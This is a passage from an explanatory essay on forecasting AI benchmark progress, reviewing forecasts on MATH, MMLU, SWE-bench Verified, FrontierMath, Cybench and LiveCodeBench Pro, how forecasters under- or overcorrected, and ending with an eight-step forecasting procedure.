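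On MMLU he relied more on trends, because more people had worked on the test and progress had been steadier. He started from the combined baseline of 74.2%. Adding 5 points for other improvements gave 79.2%, and adding a year of progress at 75% of the earlier pace gave 85%. He settled on 83%, then lowered it to 82% to account for the 18% chance that no new leading language model would appear. He kept that forecast because it was close to the Metaculus one. The actual score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile.

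The slowdown he expected on MMLU never came, but the forecast was close because the higher starting point offset most of that error.

### Checking the reasons

OpenAI reported its record of 69.6% on MATH in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The table shows Steinhardt's list of improvements next to his later account of the 18-point gain.

| Possible improvement | Estimate in July 2022 (points) | His later account (points) |
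|---|---|---|
| Better choice among sampled answers | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0, because the rules excluded it |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1, because OpenAI used less |
| Better chain-of-thought | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | +8 |
| Better balance of model size and text | 4 | +4 |
| Larger model | about 2 | +5, and +2 for more training text |

The total was close to his forecast, but several of the parts were not. He had expected the largest gain from a better way of choosing among answers, but it added nothing to the official score. He had also forgotten that a larger model usually trains on more text and that a new model may have seen less mathematics than the old one.

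The 8 points for chain-of-thought are the least certain entry. OpenAI had GPT-4 write solutions to MATH's practice problems, kept the ones that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them once. The aim was only to make GPT-4 put each step on its own line. Steinhardt suspected that this also made it better at mathematics, because a similar method had raised another model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%. He had listed better chain-of-thought in 2022, but he meant better prompts rather than further training.

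The tidy format was for the paper's main experiment, in which OpenAI collected 800,000 human judgements on individual steps of solutions and trained a second model on them to recognise good steps. Using this checker instead of a majority vote, the system solved 78% of a representative sample of the test. In 2022 Steinhardt had doubted that anyone would soon build an effective checker for problems as varied as MATH's. He excluded the 78% result because of its training data, but it would have fallen at about his 64th percentile, so the exclusion mattered little to his forecast.

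He had also estimated that if a large laboratory published a paper on mathematics that year, there was about an even chance that somebody would attach a calculator to the model, although the rules already banned calculators.

His reasons for MMLU held up better, since he had expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models. He had also expected some gain from models getting better at writing out their reasoning, but GPT-4 set its record without doing this. He expected about 3 points from methods aimed at science and mathematics, and outsiders can't check that part.

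### How much two good forecasts prove

Both of Steinhardt's results fell in the middle half of his ranges. For two independent questions, this would happen 25% of the time to a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If the forecasts follow bell curves, it would happen 20% of the time to someone whose medians are always half a standard deviation too low, and 68% of the time to someone whose ranges are twice as wide as they should be. Two such results are therefore very weak evidence about whether a forecaster is biased, and they are more likely from someone whose ranges are too wide than from someone who is well calibrated. The two questions were also not independent, since GPT-4 settled both.

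The ranking of the crowds was just as sensitive to the choice of questions. Steinhardt thought Hypermind had done better than him on MATH, because its range was narrower and still contained the result. Hypermind would have come out ahead in a contest with only that question, although it missed MMLU by 13.9 points.

The method's longer-range forecasts were less accurate. Steinhardt took the Metaculus medians for 2024 and 2025 as a rough guide to what he would have predicted. In July 2022 the median forecast for MATH was 88% by June 2025, but the record had already reached 94.8% by January 2025. The gap is 0.9 in log-odds, slightly more than majority voting had added to Minerva. New techniques are the most likely explanation, because developers had since begun training models to reason at length.

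### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest's survey covers more questions, but by then it was well known that earlier forecasts had been too low. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through (Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
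|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, then 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five results were above the median forecast, but two of those were only barely above it. Even if each forecast had been equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four of the five results would have been above the median 19% of the time. The survey is therefore only weak evidence that informed forecasters still underpredicted progress.

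The only large miss was on Cybench. The forecast allowed for a gain of 1.1 in log-odds, about the average gain from one new technique in the mathematics results of 2021 to 2023, but the actual gain was 2.1. Respondents who failed to extrapolate from past scores misjudged the slope. The expectation that laboratories would not disclose high scores is part of the timing explanation.

If laboratories had wanted to hide dangerous abilities, OpenAI would also have been slow to raise its own risk ratings. The same respondents gave a 60% chance that it would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would raise its rating for models' autonomy, and only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI thinks the third forecast was low mainly because respondents underestimated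 how much models could help people without expertise, and only slightly because they expected secrecy.

OSWorld fits the starting-point explanation better. A model can do many of its tasks without the graphical interface, but few people seem to have known this when they forecast. Cautious forecasters thought the test required a model to understand images of a screen, which language models did badly. The size of the error is uncertain, though. Epoch AI first put the result at 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the error. A major update in July 2025 also changed most of the test's tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web.

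The ranges were much better than those of 2021. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and across the five benchmarks 81% of these intervals contained the result, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Only 58% of the intervals for the leading AI companies' revenue did. Fewer than half of the respondents gave valid intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. It is unclear whether Epoch AI recounted the OSWorld intervals after correcting the result.

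### A panel of experts on hard programming problems

A forecast from the end of 2025 was far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts that a panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and others made between November 20 and December 20, 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has since scored 33%, already matching the forecast for 2030.

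A reader's comment under the report shows how a combined baseline would have helped. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one of the 15 problems, and together they had solved three, or 20%. The panel's median forecast for the best model a year later was 14%, or about two problems, which is fewer than the existing models had already solved between them.

The comment uses this to argue that GPT-5.2 was a smaller advance than its score suggests, since it solved five problems but added only two to the total. That is a fair point, but it makes the forecast look worse, because more of the gain was visible beforehand. Luck is unlikely to explain the jump. If GPT-5.2 had only its predecessors' one-in-fifteen chance on each problem, it would have solved five or more about twice in a thousand attempts.

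The test has only 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 points, and forecasters should have allowed for a wide range for that reason alone. The panel did disagree widely, which the median does not show. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute treats the miss as part of a pattern that includes MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. But this is one question, and the panel may have been more accurate on tests that have drawn less attention.

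### Corrections that went too far

Forecasters can also overreact to evidence of fast progress, as the survey's respondents did after o3's jump on FrontierMath. The analyst who reviewed the survey for Epoch AI made the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of the graduate problems might score close to 75%. The actual result at the end of the year was 40.7%.

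He later gave two reasons for the miss. The first was that the difficulty levels do not separate the problems models can solve from those they can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The second was that he had inferred too much from a single jump. This is the timing explanation in reverse, since a record that has just jumped is usually above its trend.

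The same error probably affected SWE-bench Verified, where o3 had also just raised the record. The survey's forecast was 88%. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted 85% by the middle of that year. By then the record had risen to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the 13 the scenario predicted. The scale explanation also fits, because gains shrink near the top of the curve.

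AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averages over categories of prediction range from 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but computing power then dominates the result because it accounts for 7 of the 15 predictions.

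Part of the shortfall came from the scenario's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up software research in early 2025. The group behind it later lowered that estimate so much that its figure for the end of the year was about the same as its original figure for the beginning. Another part came from an error in plotting the length of coding task that models could complete. The actual length grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's own model. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

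During 2025 the group pushed back its expectations for when powerful AI would arrive. In early 2026 other close observers moved theirs earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes how one researcher changed his mind. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, and had thought that models could complete easy-to-check software tasks about four times as long as METR's measurements suggested. By March 2026 he put the factor at around 20.

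He had missed two advantages of tasks whose results are easy to check. Developers can train a model on them more effectively, and the model can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until they pass. The second advantage needs only moderately elaborate software around the model, so part of his error fits the starting-point explanation, that people were not yet using much of what existing models could do. The rest fits the explanation based on new techniques. The factor of 20 is weaker evidence than a benchmark score because he estimated it from a few large projects and puts the length of these tasks anywhere from a month to several years.

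Someone who raised every forecast after MATH would have predicted too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, and someone who lowered every forecast after SWE-bench Verified's slow year would have predicted too little progress in these results. After a miss, it is better to find the step that failed than to shift all future forecasts in one direction.

### Who takes part

The survey's respondents were unusual. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

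A group like this would presumably expect faster progress than most people, and those who expected such machines by 2030 did give higher forecasts for the benchmarks. But they were no more accurate. Their average score was slightly lower than the others', and chance could easily explain the difference. So the survey may have done well on benchmarks partly because its respondents were optimistic and progress that year happened to be fast.

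The same questions were also on Metaculus, but only three or four people had answered each one by February 2025. Their median forecasts were 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified and 52.3% for OSWorld, both lower than the survey's. The Metaculus median was closer to the result than the survey's forecast on SWE-bench Verified, but further from it on OSWorld.

Expert knowledge didn't prevent overcorrection either. Three AI Futures Project staff members ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the organization's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did particularly well on Cybench, where most people's forecasts were too low. Their worst benchmark forecasts, on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, were too high.

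Choosing forecasters by their track record after a quiet decade tends to favour people who expect little change. Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting group, argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that predicting no change does well until it fails. He gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance. If that is the chance each year, there is an 82% chance that the catastrophe won't happen in a decade, and a forecaster who always said 0% will then have a better record than one who correctly said 2%. He also notes that his own group was relatively bullish about AI, while the forecasters chosen by the Forecasting Research Institute were more bearish.

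Comparing a forecast with a crowd's is still worthwhile, because crowds are hard to beat. ForecastBench continually compares AI models and people on forecasting questions, some taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined 527 of its forecasters, most of them too inaccurate to challenge the market. Among those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the market price they were given with the question, and none reliably beat it. These were general questions, however. On questions about AI progress, Open Philanthropy's analysis of Metaculus found that about 30% of the crowd's final forecasts did no better than a flat curve.

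### The rules in order

A forecaster can apply the corrections as follows.

1. Read the rules that settle the question, then find the current record and who measured it. She has gone wrong if her list of likely gains includes a method that the rules forbid, as Steinhardt's did with calculators. She has also gone wrong if she starts from a laboratory's own figure when somebody else will measure the result.

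2. Allow for guessing and for any ceiling below 100%, and convert past scores to log-odds. A forecast above the highest possible score is a clear sign of skipping this step. The best possible average on RE-Bench is about 1.82, and some respondents to the 2025 survey forecast more than that. If the scores lie between 30% and 70% and the deadline is close, the choice of scale should hardly matter, so a large difference between scales means she has extended the trend too far.

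3. Work out the combined baseline, and start above the record if the gap between them is unusually wide. The warning sign is a baseline that counts every question any model has ever solved. That gave a useful 20% on LiveCodeBench Pro, but such a count includes lucky answers, and it grows with the number of models tested. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems, yet no single model scored above 80.9% in 2025.

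4. Extend the trend, or borrow a first-year gain from similar tests if there is no trend. If most of the slope comes from one recent jump, she should compare forecasts at the full slope and at about half of it. A forecast that assumes a second jump as large as the first, without naming a cause, is an overcorrection.

5. List the new techniques that could raise the score, with sizes, and use the total as a second estimate alongside the trend. She is counting twice if she adds the list to a trend that already includes gains of the same kind, or if two items are versions of one idea. Where there is no trend, the list can raise the median, and in every case it should widen the upper end of the range.

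6. Change the forecast for training compute only if she expects compute to grow faster or slower than it did during the period the trend covers. The rule fails when developers put their money elsewhere. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed, with great uncertainty, that no leading company had completed a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. Scores on Cybench and OSWorld had risen steeply in the meantime, so a forecaster who looked only at training runs would have expected too little.

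7. Estimate how many record-setting results laboratories will publish before the deadline, and give a separate score for each case. If a slight change in the release rate moves the median by several points, the cases are too sharply divided, and she should spread each one over a range. If she has raised the median only because releases have become more frequent, she has counted the trend's progress again.

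8. Set the range, and then compare the whole forecast with a crowd's. Over many questions, about one result in five should fall outside her 80% intervals. If almost none do, her ranges are too wide, and if many do on the same side, her medians are biased. She should move towards the crowd only as far as it may know something she doesn't. If her only reason for moving is that her earlier forecasts were too low, she should go back to the step that caused those misses and correct it there.
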